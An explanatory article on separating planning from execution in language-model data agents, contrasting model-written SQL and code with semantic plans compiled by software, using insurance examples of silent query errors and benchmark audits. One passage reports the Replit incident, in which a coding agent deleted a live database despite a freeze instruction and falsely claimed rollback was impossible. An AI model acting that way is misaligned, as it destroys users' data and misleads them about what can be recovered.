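# Separating planning from execution in language-model agents: structured plans versus model-written code for regulated data

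## What does it mean to separate planning from execution when a model works with data?

Separating planning from execution means having a language model work out what the user wants to know from the data and state it in a fixed form. Conventional software then checks that statement, turns it into a database query and runs it. More commonly, the model writes the query, or a whole program, itself. The choice matters most in fields such as insurance, medicine and drug manufacture, where someone may later have to show how a figure was produced.

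Systems of both kinds are usually agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes an agent as a system that uses a language model to reason through problems, plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks. Many agents work one step at a time, reading each result before choosing the next action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the alternative, in which a "planner" writes the whole plan before an "executor" carries it out. The executor can be a second language model or plain code. For regulated data, the interesting case is the plain-code executor, which contains no model.

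### Databases, queries and semantic layers

A relational database keeps information in tables. Androutsopoulos's 1996 thesis, *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces to Temporal Databases*, uses a small table called "salaries", with one column for the employee and one for the salary. It lists J. Adams at 17,000 and T. Smith at 19,000. A query is a request to the database in a formal language, most often SQL. The query `SELECT salary FROM salaries WHERE employee = 'T.Smith'` looks up Smith's salary and returns 19000. When a question spans several tables, the query needs a join, an instruction to match rows in one table with rows in another, such as orders with the customers who placed them.

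Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an ordinary question into such a query. *LuthorSQL* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as producing an executable query from a question, a database and perhaps a hint. The query counts as correct if it returns exactly the same rows as a reference query.

To calculate revenue from a database, someone has to know which columns to add up. A semantic layer is a maintained file that records such knowledge once, so that software can generate the SQL from it. dbt Labs' *About MetricFlow*, the vendor's guide to one such generator, uses an imaginary shop as an example. One entry in the shop's file defines the measure `order_total` as the sum of a column in the orders table, and other entries list the keys that link orders to customers. When a user asks for `order_total` by day, MetricFlow writes the query. dbt Labs warns that without the shared file, analysts end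 up with several versions of the same calculation.

Engineers call software like this "trusted" in the limited sense that people wrote it, tested it and gave it a version number before the question arrived, and it behaves the same way each time. Language models are less consistent. In *PlanCompiler*, Harikumar (2026) found small differences between repeated runs of model-written programs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

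A trusted metric definition can still be wrong. The MetricFlow guide has an example metric labelled "Food % of order total" whose formula divides food revenue by the number of customers. A semantic layer containing that definition would give every user the same mislabelled figure every time.

### One question, five degrees of freedom

In *SemPlan*, Teixeira (2026) built several designs for an imaginary trading company to compare them on the same questions. One question was about net revenue in January 2022 from consumer customers in the North region who bought through the online channel. Suppose the company has an orders table and a customers table, and defines net revenue as the gross value of orders minus discounts and refunds. What the model writes to answer the question depends on how much of the work the designers leave to it.

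With the most freedom, it writes a program:

```
orders = pd.read_sql("SELECT * FROM orders", db)
customers = pd.read_sql("SELECT * FROM customers", db)
rows = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
rows = rows.query("segment == 'consumer' and region == 'North' "
                  "and channel == 'online'")
rows = rows.query("'2022-01-01' <= order_date < '2022-02-01'")
print((rows.gross - rows.discount - rows.refund).sum())
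```

This is Python, so the program isn't limited to arithmetic. It can loop, branch, write files or open a network connection unless its surroundings prevent it, so designers often run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. Harikumar cites smolagents, an agent toolkit from the company Hugging Face, as a system designed around this openness.

A narrower design has the model write only SQL, and puts a guard in front of the database:

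```
SELECT SUM(o.gross - o.discount - o.refund) AS net_revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.segment = 'consumer' AND c.region = 'North'
  AND o.channel = 'online'
  AND o.order_date >= '2022-01-01' AND o.order_date < '2022-02-01';
```

In Teixeira's version, the guard parses the query, compares its parts with a list of permitted ones, limits its complexity, allows only reading, and stops it if it runs too long or returns too many rows. These checks cover what the query may access and how much work it may cause, but not whether it measures net revenue. That depends on many choices the model made when it wrote the query. It chose the join, used the customer's region rather than, say, a region recorded on the order, used the order date rather than the payment date, and wrote the formula for net revenue, perhaps from a definition in its instructions.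 *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) lists such decisions in general terms, including the path between tables, the business role of each party, the level of aggregation, and where each filter applies. A model that writes SQL directly makes all of these decisions implicitly, inside one block of text.

A third possibility is to give the model a fixed set of typed tools, functions that accept only certain kinds of argument:

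```
aggregate(metric="net_revenue", segment="consumer",
          region="North", channel="online", month="2022-01")
```

The formula and the join are now in the function, which a programmer wrote. Teixeira's tools cover aggregation, ranking, comparison between periods, comparison with budget, contract status and the description of fields. The model can make a limited number of calls and cannot invent a tool, but it still decides which tools to call and in what order. If a user asks how January compared with December, the model might call the period-comparison tool once, or call `aggregate` twice and subtract the results itself.

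Under the fourth design the model fills in a semantic plan, a structured request in business terms:

```
{ "operation": "total",
  "metric": "net_revenue",
  "filters": { "segment": "consumer", "region": "North",
               "channel": "online" },
  "period": { "from": "2022-01-01", "to": "2022-01-31" },
  "group_by": "none" }
```

For a question this simple, the plan looks almost the same as the tool call, but the two are handled differently. After a tool call, the result goes back to the model, which picks another call or stops. A semantic plan is the entire request. Software checks it, looks up `net_revenue` in the definitions, finds the permitted join, writes the query and runs it. Ai's system tightly restricts the model, which can only select from options that software has retrieved for that question and cannot name a table, a column or a join condition.

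The tightest design runs only programs that people approved in advance. The model's output is shorter still:

```
request:  total net revenue
values:   consumer; North; online; January 2022
```

Bray, Green and colleagues (2026), in *From Question to Evidence*, do not let the model name the program either. A fixed rule maps the accepted request to one reviewed program and fills in the values. If no rule covers the request, the system asks for clarification or rejects it.

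A relational database still needs a SQL query under a semantic plan or an approved program, and the query that software produces for the revenue question might match the guarded SQL above line for line. Teixeira likewise notes that the semantic design still uses SQL, which the application writes. The difference is that a person chose the join and the formula for all such questions before anyone asked this one.

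The model still has to interpret the question correctly. If it puts gross revenue in the plan when the user meant net, the executor will compute gross revenue correctly and return the wrong answer. Ai describes the separation as moving the model's variability from building the SQL to choosing the plan, and does not claim to remove it.

When the code is written matters as much as who writes it. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a language model writes the code once, ahead of time. After the code passes validation, it handles each transaction as ordinary software, with model calls allowed only for narrow subtasks. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) defends this approach on the ground that code is its own explanation: an analyst can read, test and correct it, and once validated it runs the same way every time. That argument is fair for code that someone has time to read, but it is harder to apply to a query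 the model writes while the user waits. In the dispute over these designs, "model-written code" refers to code written like this, at the time of the request.

### Three things called a plan

Papers on this subject use "plan" to mean different things. Del Rosario and colleagues apply it to anything from a numbered list of instructions in English to a JSON object (structured text with named fields) or a graph of dependent steps. For the revenue question, an English plan might be to find the January orders, keep the consumer customers in the North, and add up their online revenue. Such a plan doesn't determine who writes the SQL. Something still has to turn each step into an action, and if a language model does that, the model still writes the query, only later.

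A fixed sequence of tool calls settles more in advance. In Harikumar's system, the model picks steps from a registry and supplies their parameters. Software then runs seven structural checks, including whether every step exists and whether each step's output type fits the next step's input. It then assembles a Python program from templates stored on disk and does not call the model again. This fixes the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order, before any data comes in. The plan can still contain model-written SQL, because one of the registered steps accepts an SQL query as its input. Harikumar found that the model sometimes sent grouped totals through that step when a more constrained one was available.

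A semantic plan specifies the measure, filters, grouping and period. It contains no steps, so the executor determines the order of operations.

The file format is a poor guide to which sort of plan a system uses. In *SQLStructEval* (2026), the model fills in a JSON form and a compiler turns it into SQL, but the form's fields include tables, joins and conditions, so the model still makes the relational choices. *LuthorSQL* is slightly closer to a semantic plan. Its model also fills slots in a structured query plan, but software infers the joins from the links declared between tables.

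*A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes a system that is harder to classify. Its agent writes a request that lists metrics, filters and groupings as business concepts, and a deterministic compiler converts the request to SQL. The request is a semantic plan, but the agent then takes the real table and column names from the compiled SQL and writes the final query itself. Kim and colleagues designed it this way because the request language doesn't support recursive queries, arbitrary subqueries or advanced calculations over ordered rows, all of which hard questions can require. Because a system can have a semantic layer and a deterministic compiler and still run a query written by a language model, it is worth checking whether the model or the compiler wrote the final query.

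### Older relatives

Most of this predates language models. Programmers have long used parameterised queries to keep users' text out of their SQL. The programmer writes the query once with a gap in it, such as `WHERE region = ?`, and the database receives the value, such as "North", separately. Whatever the user types therefore cannot become part of the command. An approved program with slots for region and month works the same way on a larger scale, with a language model filling the slots.

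Systems that take questions in English are old too. *Natural Language Web Interface for Database (NLWIDB)* (2013) describes LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks and was demonstrated informally at a lunar science conference in 1971. By the time Androutsopoulos wrote his thesis, such interfaces had a standard architecture. A grammar converts the question into an intermediate language, typically some form of logic, which captures its meaning "without referring to particular database constructs". A second component translates that expression into SQL. He valued the split because the language half could stay the same when the database changed, and he proved the second translation correct for his own system. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of the field, says an intermediate language should be unambiguous and reusable, and a designer of semantic plans would want the same. Ai credits earlier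 systems such as ATHENA (2016), which translated English into a business-level query and then into SQL, and he does not claim that typed plans or deterministic translation are new. The language model has mainly replaced the hand-built grammar, to which designers had to add vocabulary for every new subject.

Medical research adopted a similar restriction to protect privacy. *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that began in 2009 and lets researchers analyse patient data held at several institutions without moving it. Researchers can call only special DataSHIELD functions, not ordinary commands in R, the statistical language it is built on. According to *Deep generative models in DataSHIELD*, the organisation that runs each server approves which functions they can use. There is no equivalent of R's `print`, because printing would show researchers individual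 records. By default, the server also withholds a table of counts if any cell represents fewer than three observations.

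## What goes wrong when a model writes the query or code itself, even with no attacker?

A query that runs and returns a believable number but measures the wrong thing is more dangerous than one that fails with an error message, because after an error the user at least knows that there is no answer yet. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls these "deceptive failures", and Ai calls them wrong-but-executed. They happen even when the user is honest and nobody has tampered with the data. Prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the model's input to make it follow their instructions, is a separate danger.

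### A premium counted twice

Suppose an insurer has one policy with a premium of 1,000 and two claims against it, one for 300 and one for 200. A manager asks for total premiums and total claims, and the model writes:

```
SELECT SUM(p.premium) AS premiums, SUM(c.amount) AS claims
FROM policies p
JOIN claims c ON c.policy_id = p.policy_id;
```

The join pairs the policy with each of its claims. Before the database adds anything up, it therefore has two rows:

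| Policy | Premium | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| P1 | 1,000 | 200 |

The claims add up to 500, which is right, but the premiums add up to 2,000, which is double the real figure. The SQL is valid and the join uses the correct key, so the database returns no error. If the manager divides claims by premiums to see how the business is doing, they get 25% instead of 50%.

The trouble comes from a change of grain, meaning what one row stands for. In the policies table a row is a policy. After the join a row is a claim, but the premium still belongs to the policy, so it appears once per claim. (Ai's compiler avoids this by totalling each measure separately before combining them.)

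The mistake is harder to see with more policies. Suppose there are three policies with premiums of 1,000 each, where the first has two claims, the second has one and the third has none. The join counts the first premium twice and the second once, and it drops the third because that policy has no claim to match. The total is 3,000, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. If another claim arrives on the first policy, the total rises to 4,000, although no new policy has been sold. Adding up only the distinct premiums doesn't fix this. It returns 1,000, because the three premiums are equal and the database keeps just one of them.

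People make this mistake too. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues checked 121 reference queries from Spider 2.0, a benchmark built on company-style databases. In at least four, the annotators had not noticed that a join or similar operation had multiplied the rows.

### Wrong role, wrong measure, missing filter

Ai's tests used an insurance database in which a single table links people and companies to policies. A code in each row gives the role: PH for the policy holder, AG for the agent who sold the policy, UW for the underwriter. Suppose a manager asks for the premiums on all policies sold by agent 2. A query that uses PH instead of AG adds up the premiums on policies that agent 2 bought. If the query leaves the code out, the total includes policies that agent 2 bought, sold or underwrote. Either way the total looks ordinary, and someone who doesn't already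 know roughly what agent 2 sells would have no reason to doubt it.

A query can also use the wrong definition of a measure. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an internal agent at a large online marketplace. One task was to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before. In one run the agent's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the correct ones, but it had taken them from a table that was not the company's designated source for revenue. An error that small is harmless for many purposes, but nothing guarantees that the two tables will stay so close, and the finance department could not trace the number back to its own records. The stronger of the two model configurations gave a complete, plausible answer in all 30 of its finance runs, but did not use the designated table in 15 of them.

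Writing the right definition into the model's instructions helps only if the model uses it. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) fine-tuned models on questions that came with notes explaining local terms. The models systematically ignored the notes and relied on what they had learned in earlier training, so Zhu and Choi had to add a separate reward for using the notes.

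Missing filters are perhaps the easiest of these errors to make, because the question usually doesn't mention the filter. Many companies mark records as void instead of deleting them, so a query for total premiums needs a condition such as `status <> 'void'`. A manager who asks for "total premiums" won't think to mention that. Jin and colleagues found a real case in BIRD, another widely used benchmark. One of its databases lists Californian schools and school districts in the same table, distinguished by a column called `rtype`. The annotators had labelled that column "unuseful", and several of their queries about schools leave out the condition that excludes the districts. Four Spider 2.0 queries did include a date filter but lost the last day's records, because they converted the end date to midnight at the start of that day.

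Ai tested how often a current model makes such mistakes by having GPT-5.6 Luna write SQL for 38 insurance questions, three times each. Of the 114 runs, 29 executed but gave a wrong answer. In seven more, a second model judged that the query matched the reference only because of the particular data in the test database. The test was hard because the model saw the table definitions but no business definitions, and it could not decline a question. A model with better information would presumably avoid some of the errors.

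Repeating a question does not settle which answer is right. Kolli and colleagues asked the agent each of 50 questions three times. With the stronger configuration, the agent changed which tables it used or how it interpreted the question between runs on 41 of them, and only one question gave a stable result. A manager who asks once sees a single confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

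### Reading too much, and breaking things

A query can return the right number and still expose data unnecessarily. The Python program for the trading company's revenue question loaded the entire orders and customers tables to print one total. In a hospital, the equivalent program would copy every patient's record into memory to count the patients on one ward. If the program then printed some rows so the model could check its work, those records would also go to whoever runs the model.

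A missing filter is more serious when it is the one that keeps clients' data separate. A software company often stores many client firms' records in the same tables, with a column that identifies the client. If the model forgets the condition on that column, one client's report includes another client's data. The mistake is no bigger than forgetting to exclude voided policies, but it breaches confidentiality. The database can apply this condition automatically to every request from a client, so it is unwise to rely on the query's author, whether model or person, to include it.

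A query written by a model can also overload the database. A join that omits its matching condition pairs every row of one table with every row of the other, so 100,000 orders and 50,000 customers produce five billion rows. *ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) lists timeouts and cost overruns among the results of such joins. *REGAL* (Agrawal, 2026), which describes a design from Adobe, gives scans with no upper bound as one reason not to let a model write SQL over company data. It adds that if a model does write the SQL, read-only access and cost limits need extra layers of software. The paper argues from engineering experience and does not measure how often unbounded scans happen. Database administrators already use the remedies it mentions to protect systems from human analysts.

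The worst accidents happen when the model can write to the database as well as read it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin described the events on X as they happened. The agent wrote that the database could not be rolled back, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

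The agent had permission to change the live data, and the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Whatever the model generated, a separate development copy would have confined the damage to test records, and a login without permission to alter or delete data would have made the command fail.

Lemkin's agent was building software, though, which sometimes requires changing a database. An agent that only answers questions about premiums or patients never needs to change one. A read-only login prevents this kind of accident whether the model writes SQL or fills in a semantic plan, so the Replit case supports careful permissions more than it supports keeping the model from writing queries. A read-only login would not have prevented the doubled premium, the wrong role or the missing filter, because those errors occurred in queries that only read data.

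### How good is text-to-SQL now?

Models write database queries much better than they did two years ago, but they still score below human experts on BIRD, which is one of the two benchmarks researchers cite most, along with Spider 2.0. BIRD has over 12,500 pairs of questions and queries from 95 databases, according to Google Cloud, which reported a score of 76.13% on the benchmark's single-model track in October 2025. Human experts score 92.96%. In June 2026, Gemini-SQL2, a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, took first place with 80.04%. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* put OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh at about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%.

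By late August the leaderboard had reached 82%, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which puts two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at roughly 85%. The paper's own model, ReViSQL-K2.6, was made by training the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 on 2,500 BIRD questions that experts had checked and corrected. On a corrected subset of BIRD, it scores 91.4% with a single answer. When it writes 16 queries and takes the most common result, it scores 93.0%, which still leaves about one answer in fourteen wrong. That score is just above the human mark, but the comparison is approximate because the human figure comes from BIRD's own test set.

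XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* describes a benchmark meant to be closer to the work companies do, with databases that often have more than 1,000 columns and queries that often exceed 100 lines. When the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of its tasks. Spider 2.0-Snow is a version with 547 questions on the cloud database Snowflake. At the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini led its leaderboard with a score of 90.31. A system from AT&T and RelationalAI scored 86.28, and one that Paytm built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.63.

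These scores belong to whole systems and depend heavily on the software around the model. On the same leaderboard, Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78 inside the benchmark's own basic agent and 61.43 inside one from the Chinese company Meituan. An organisation that connects a strong model to its database with a simple prompt shouldn't expect the top score. Published research systems can also score well below it. *APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), whose agent explores the data before writing its query, reports 53.03% on Spider 2.0-Snow and 70.65% on BIRD's development set.

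A company's database may also differ from the benchmark's. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, had AI coding agents build text-to-SQL systems for an Oracle database by fine-tuning small models, then tested each system on 100 questions from a real customer. One system scored 75.8% on the original Spider benchmark and had the highest BIRD score of the eight systems, yet 13 of its 100 customer queries failed to compile. Another system had 23 failures, and the one a human engineer had delivered had 6. These failures are visible, but the customer test checked only whether the SQL was valid, so some of the queries that passed may have measured the wrong thing.

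### How a wrong query can match the right answer

Grading a query by whether its result matches the reference query's on one test database can pass a faulty query, as the three-policy insurer example shows. If the test database held exactly those three policies, the faulty join and the reference query would both return 3,000, and the grader would mark the model's query correct. Ai describes a similar case, in which a naive join and the correct query both return 2 on the test data. After he added rows that should not have changed the answer, the naive join returned 3 and the correct query still returned 2.

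Jin and colleagues found a subtler example in BIRD. One question is which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, and the database stores lap times as text. Text sorts character by character, so an eleven-minute lap comes before a two-minute lap because "1" comes before "2". No driver in the database had taken that long, so a query that sorted the text gave the same answer as one that sorted the actual times. To expose the mistake, the auditors added a fictional driver with an eleven-minute third lap to the data.

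Zhu and Choi measured how often such coincidences occur when result-matching decides whether a model gets a reward during training, and found an average false-positive rate of 32.8%. The rate is for queries written during training and does not transfer directly to a leaderboard, but it is too high to ignore. Training this way also rewards a model for some of its silent errors.

One answer is to test queries on several databases designed so that right and wrong queries return different results. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates these databases automatically, varying features such as duplicate rows and empty values. When two queries return different results, it shows the developer a small database where this happens. The method detects differences from a reference query, so it is reliable only if the reference is correct.

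BIRD's official scorer also misses duplicate rows, because it removes them before comparing results. A query that should list ten customers but lists each of them five times counts as correct. Zhou and Lin rescored the published output of one text-to-SQL system, run with three open models, and found that accuracy fell by 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points when duplicates were counted. With Gemma-3-27B, it fell from 70.50% to 63.71%. Duplicates may only make a list untidy, but they make the total wrong if a dashboard adds up the rows.

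Zhou and Lin's own guard checks for results in which at least 80% of the rows are redundant copies. It would not catch the doubled premium, because that query returns a single row and no duplicates remain in the result.

The benchmarks themselves contain many errors. Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of the 498 problems in BIRD's Mini-Dev set, and in 66.1% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow problems they could check. Some errors were in the question or the supplied notes, and others were in the reference SQL. Jin, Choi and colleagues later put the Spider 2.0-Snow rate at 62.8% in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). They also found that correcting BIRD moved some systems by up to nine places in the ranking.

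These errors often make models look worse than they are. When the first of the two studies corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the accuracy of a system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. Alrashed and colleagues, who checked Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, traced more than two-thirds of the apparent model failures to flawed labels. But the errors can also inflate a model's score. OpenSearch-SQL's accuracy fell from 71% to 69% on the corrected questions. In four cases, its query had the same mistake as the human-written reference query, a count that failed to exclude duplicates, so the original benchmark had marked it correct.

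That makes the score of 90.31 on Spider 2.0-Snow hard to interpret. If a large share of the reference answers were still wrong, a system could reach 90% only by reproducing many of the annotators' mistakes. But Jin and colleagues examined the questions before the benchmark's maintainers clarified some ambiguous ones in July 2025, and not every annotation error changes a query's result, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than the error rate they found.

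## How does a plan become a query?

Suppose a manager at an insurance company wants the total premiums and total loss for each policy that agent 2 sold, listed with the policy number and the policy holder. Premiums and losses are in separate tables, and a policy can have several rows in each. The agent and the policy holder are in the same table, and only the role code tells them apart.

In Ai's system, which he calls semantic path compilation, the model makes a series of narrow choices about what the manager meant, and software does the rest. "Compilation", as usual in programming, means translating one formal language into another by fixed rules. The "path" is the route through the database from one thing to another, such as from a policy to the agent who sold it.

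### The definitions

Before the system can answer anything, someone has to write down what the insurer's terms mean. Ai divides this work into a semantic model, which describes measures and relationships in business terms, and a physical mapping, which records where the database keeps them. A few lines for the manager's request could look like this, with the two parts merged and the table names simplified:

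```
relationships:
  sold_by:
    from: policy
    to: party
    table: party_role
    condition: role_code = 'AG'
  held_by:
    from: policy
    to: party
    table: party_role
    condition: role_code = 'PH'

measures:
  total_premium:
    description: Premiums charged on a policy
    formula: SUM(premium.amount)
    one_row_is: a premium charge
  total_loss:
    description: Claim payments plus reserves
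    formula: SUM(loss.amount)
    one_row_is: a payment or a reserve
```

A party is any person or company connected with a policy. The entries `sold_by` and `held_by` use the same table and the same key, so the database's own list of tables and keys would show only one link between policies and parties. Giving each role its own entry lets the rest of the system treat selling and holding as different relationships. It also puts the code AG in an entry, so the model cannot omit it.

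The `total_loss` entry defines what counts as a loss. Whoever writes it has to decide whether to count only what the insurer has paid on claims or to add reserves, the money set aside for claims that are still open.

Kim and colleagues organise their definitions in a similar way. Each entry has a plain-English description for the language model and a separate field with the exact column expression for the compiler. Joins are listed separately and can include repairs to untidy data, such as trimming stray spaces from a key before matching it. They also warn that a team that tunes its descriptions against known test questions can end up writing hints to the answers, which raises the test score but may make the system worse at new questions. They recommend reviewing the definitions like code and keeping joins and formulas out of the descriptions.

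### From phrases to routes

The model first quotes the phrases in the manager's request that need a definition, such as "total premiums", "total loss", "sold by agent 2" and "policy holder". Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases because software can compare them with the request character by character. If the model returned "net premiums", which the manager never mentioned, the software could easily detect the mismatch.

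Software then looks up the phrases in the definitions. "Total premiums" maps to `total_premium`, and "policy number" maps to a column of the policy table. If several definitions could fit, the model chooses among them, but it cannot add its own.

*TGMS* (Zhang, 2026) applies a related rule to a different kind of database, which stores networks such as who emailed whom and keeps a history of corrections. Every identifier in a plan must come from the user's question or an earlier step. If the model makes up an account number, software rejects the plan before anything runs.

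Next, Ai's software searches for permitted ways to get from policies to the other things in the request. The definitions form a graph, with concepts as the points and relationships as the lines between them. For a policy and a party, the search might produce this list:

```
r_41c   policy -> party   agent who sold the policy
r_9e0   policy -> party   policy holder
r_b27   policy -> party   underwriter of the policy
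```

The model picks a route by giving its label, an arbitrary string such as `r_41c` that contains no table name, key or role code. If the model had to copy out the join condition instead, it could leave out the role code, and the result might still be valid SQL. Software can reject an altered label because it matches nothing on the list.

The model can still choose the wrong route. `r_b27` is a real label, and a plan that used it would retrieve policies that party 2 underwrote. Reading "sold by" correctly is much easier than writing the join, but software cannot do it for the model.

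Sometimes there is no route between two tables because nobody has defined a relationship between them. Ai's system then has to refuse until someone extends the definitions, even if the tables share a column and an analyst could join them in a minute. A shared column makes a join possible, but the joined rows may still mean nothing to the business.

### A form built for one question

The model submits its choices in a form, which in many systems is the same for every question. In Teixeira's semantic design, the model supplies an operation, metrics, dimensions (the categories to group by), filters, a time grain, a sort order and a limit, along with fields for comparisons, clarification and confidence. Software then checks the names and types.

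A model filling in a general form can still enter names that do not exist. In 6,000 runs across four designs, Teixeira recorded 78 failures in which the model used an identifier missing from the catalogue and 1,051 in which its output broke the required format. These counts include the design in which the model writes SQL, so they do not measure the semantic form alone, but they suggest that a model given a form can't be relied on to fill it in correctly.

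Ai's software builds a new form for each request, after the lookup, and puts in only what it has retrieved. For the manager's request, the field for routes would accept the three labels above and nothing else. A completed form might read:

```
{ "measures": ["total_premium", "total_loss"],
  "filter":   { "route": "r_41c", "party": "2" },
  "group_by": ["policy_number",
               { "route": "r_9e0", "show": "party" }] }
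```

The plan calls for filtering policies by agent 2 and displaying the policy holder. A model could easily confuse the two, since both are parties and come from the same table.

Restricting the form makes the lookup more important. Suppose the software failed to connect "total loss" with `total_loss` and retrieved only a measure of claim payments. The right option would be missing from the form, and the model would have to stop or use claim payments instead. If it used claim payments, the manager would get an answer that looked complete but left out the reserves.

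### Writing the SQL

Software reviews the completed plan, and if the plan passes, a compiler turns it into SQL. The compiler replaces each route label with the join it stands for, including the role code. Here it joins `party_role` twice, once to find the agent and once to find the policy holder, because each row of that table records a single role. If the query joined the table only once, for the agent, and read the policy holder from the same row, it would list agent 2 as the holder of every policy.

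The compiler also adds up each measure at its own grain before joining anything. Suppose a policy has premium charges of 600 and 400, and losses of 300 and 200. Joining the charges directly to the losses would produce four rows and double both totals. The ratio of losses to premiums would still be correct, so a manager who checked only the ratio would miss the error.

The compiled query avoids this by reducing premiums to one row per policy, doing the same for losses, and joining only then:

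```
WITH premiums AS (
  SELECT policy_id, SUM(amount) AS total_premium
  FROM premium
  GROUP BY policy_id
),
losses AS (
  SELECT policy_id, SUM(amount) AS total_loss
  FROM loss
  GROUP BY policy_id
)
SELECT p.policy_number, holder.party_id AS policy_holder,
       premiums.total_premium, losses.total_loss
FROM policy p
JOIN party_role agent   ON agent.policy_id = p.policy_id
                       AND agent.role_code = 'AG'
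                       AND agent.party_id = 2
JOIN party_role holder  ON holder.policy_id = p.policy_id
                       AND holder.role_code = 'PH'
LEFT JOIN premiums      ON premiums.policy_id = p.policy_id
LEFT JOIN losses        ON losses.policy_id = p.policy_id;
```

The `WITH` section creates two temporary results, each with one row per policy, so joining them doesn't duplicate rows. The `LEFT JOIN` keeps policies that have no losses, which an ordinary join would drop. Ai calls this treatment of measures "grain lowering", after "lowering", the compiler term for rewriting a general instruction as more detailed ones.

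If a couple hold a policy jointly, this query returns two rows for it, one per holder, and each row shows the full premium. Both rows are correct because the manager asked for policies by holder. But if the manager later adds up the premium column in a spreadsheet, the total will include that premium twice.

Ai wrote the compiler as a set of general rules for filters, joins, totals, dates and sorting. He intended it to need new code only for a new kind of operation, not for each new question, but he has not tested this on combinations of operations that are new to the compiler. He also improved the compiler while looking at the questions in his insurance benchmark, so some of its rules may work better on those questions than on another company's.

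### The release rule

The system releases a query only if three conditions hold. With *p* for the plan and *q* for the SQL, the rule is:

```
release(q)  ⇔  review(p) = accept  ∧  compile(p) = q  ∧  violations(q) = ∅
```

The sign ⇔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set.

The review examines the request before any SQL exists. It should reject a plan containing a route label that the software never issued, for instance. Compilation can still fail after the review accepts a plan if the definitions lack something the compiler needs. In Kim and colleagues' system, the compiler could not assemble a query because nobody had declared one of the joins. The user then gets no answer, whereas a language model in the compiler's place could invent a plausible join and continue.

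The last condition applies to the finished SQL. Even trusted compilers have bugs, and a separate check can catch some of them. Ai's checker parses the query and looks for undeclared joins, missing role conditions, unfamiliar formulas for known measures, values with no source, and unsafe ways of totalling. If a bug dropped the condition `role_code = 'AG'`, the checker should report a violation, and the manager would get no answer instead of a list of every policy connected with party 2.

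An empty set of violations is not a proof, because the checker cannot analyse some queries and marks those findings as undecidable. In the version Ai tested, undecidable findings did not block the query, so he calls the output "checked" rather than "certified". A more cautious system could also block queries with undecidable findings, but it would then refuse some correct queries.

If the software rejects a plan, the model gets one fresh attempt before the system refuses. In Ai's main test, 10 of 114 runs used the second attempt, and nine of those produced SQL. Zhang's system instead gives the model a structured list of what was wrong and allows up to three revisions.

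Extra attempts reduce refusals, but they also give the model more chances to submit a permitted plan for a slightly different question, for example by swapping an unavailable measure for a similar one. The checks cannot establish whether a permitted plan is what the user meant. Neither system's retry limit rules out such a substitution, but a lower limit makes it less likely.

### Where chance remains

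Ai's compiler always writes the same SQL when the plan, definitions, mapping and compiler version are the same. The steps that involve the model can still vary.

| Step | Who or what does it | Can it vary between runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Quote phrases from the request | Model | Yes |
| Find definitions and list routes | Software | Not for the same phrases |
| Choose definitions and routes | Model | Yes |
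| Build the form | Software | Not for the same options |
| Fill in the form | Model | Yes |
| Review the plan, write the SQL, check it | Software | Not for the same plan and versions |
| Run the query | Database | Only in row order, if the data is unchanged |

Variation in an early step can affect later ones. If the model quotes "policy sold by agent 2" in one run and only "agent 2" in the next, the software may retrieve different options and build a different form, even though it follows the same rules. Different plans can also lead to the same answer, for example if they list the same measures in a different order. With plans, 113 of Ai's 114 runs ended in a correct answer and the other in a refusal, so any variation in earlier steps rarely changed the result the user received.

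Organisations can't always reduce the model's randomness, either. Ai requested a temperature of zero for the comparison runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote SQL directly, but the provider rejected the setting.

The plan helps an auditor because it records the model's choices. Software can regenerate the SQL from the stored plan and the right versions of the definitions and compiler, without calling the model. Zhang's system also stores a digest of each result, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, so anyone who reruns the plan on the same data can check whether the results match. Asking the original question again in English is a weaker test because the model might fill in the form differently.

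Even with a deterministic compiler, rerunning an experiment requires the original versions of the databases and code. Ai did not archive the databases or the exact state of the code from his main experiment, so nobody can now rerun it from start to finish.

### How MetricFlow generates joins

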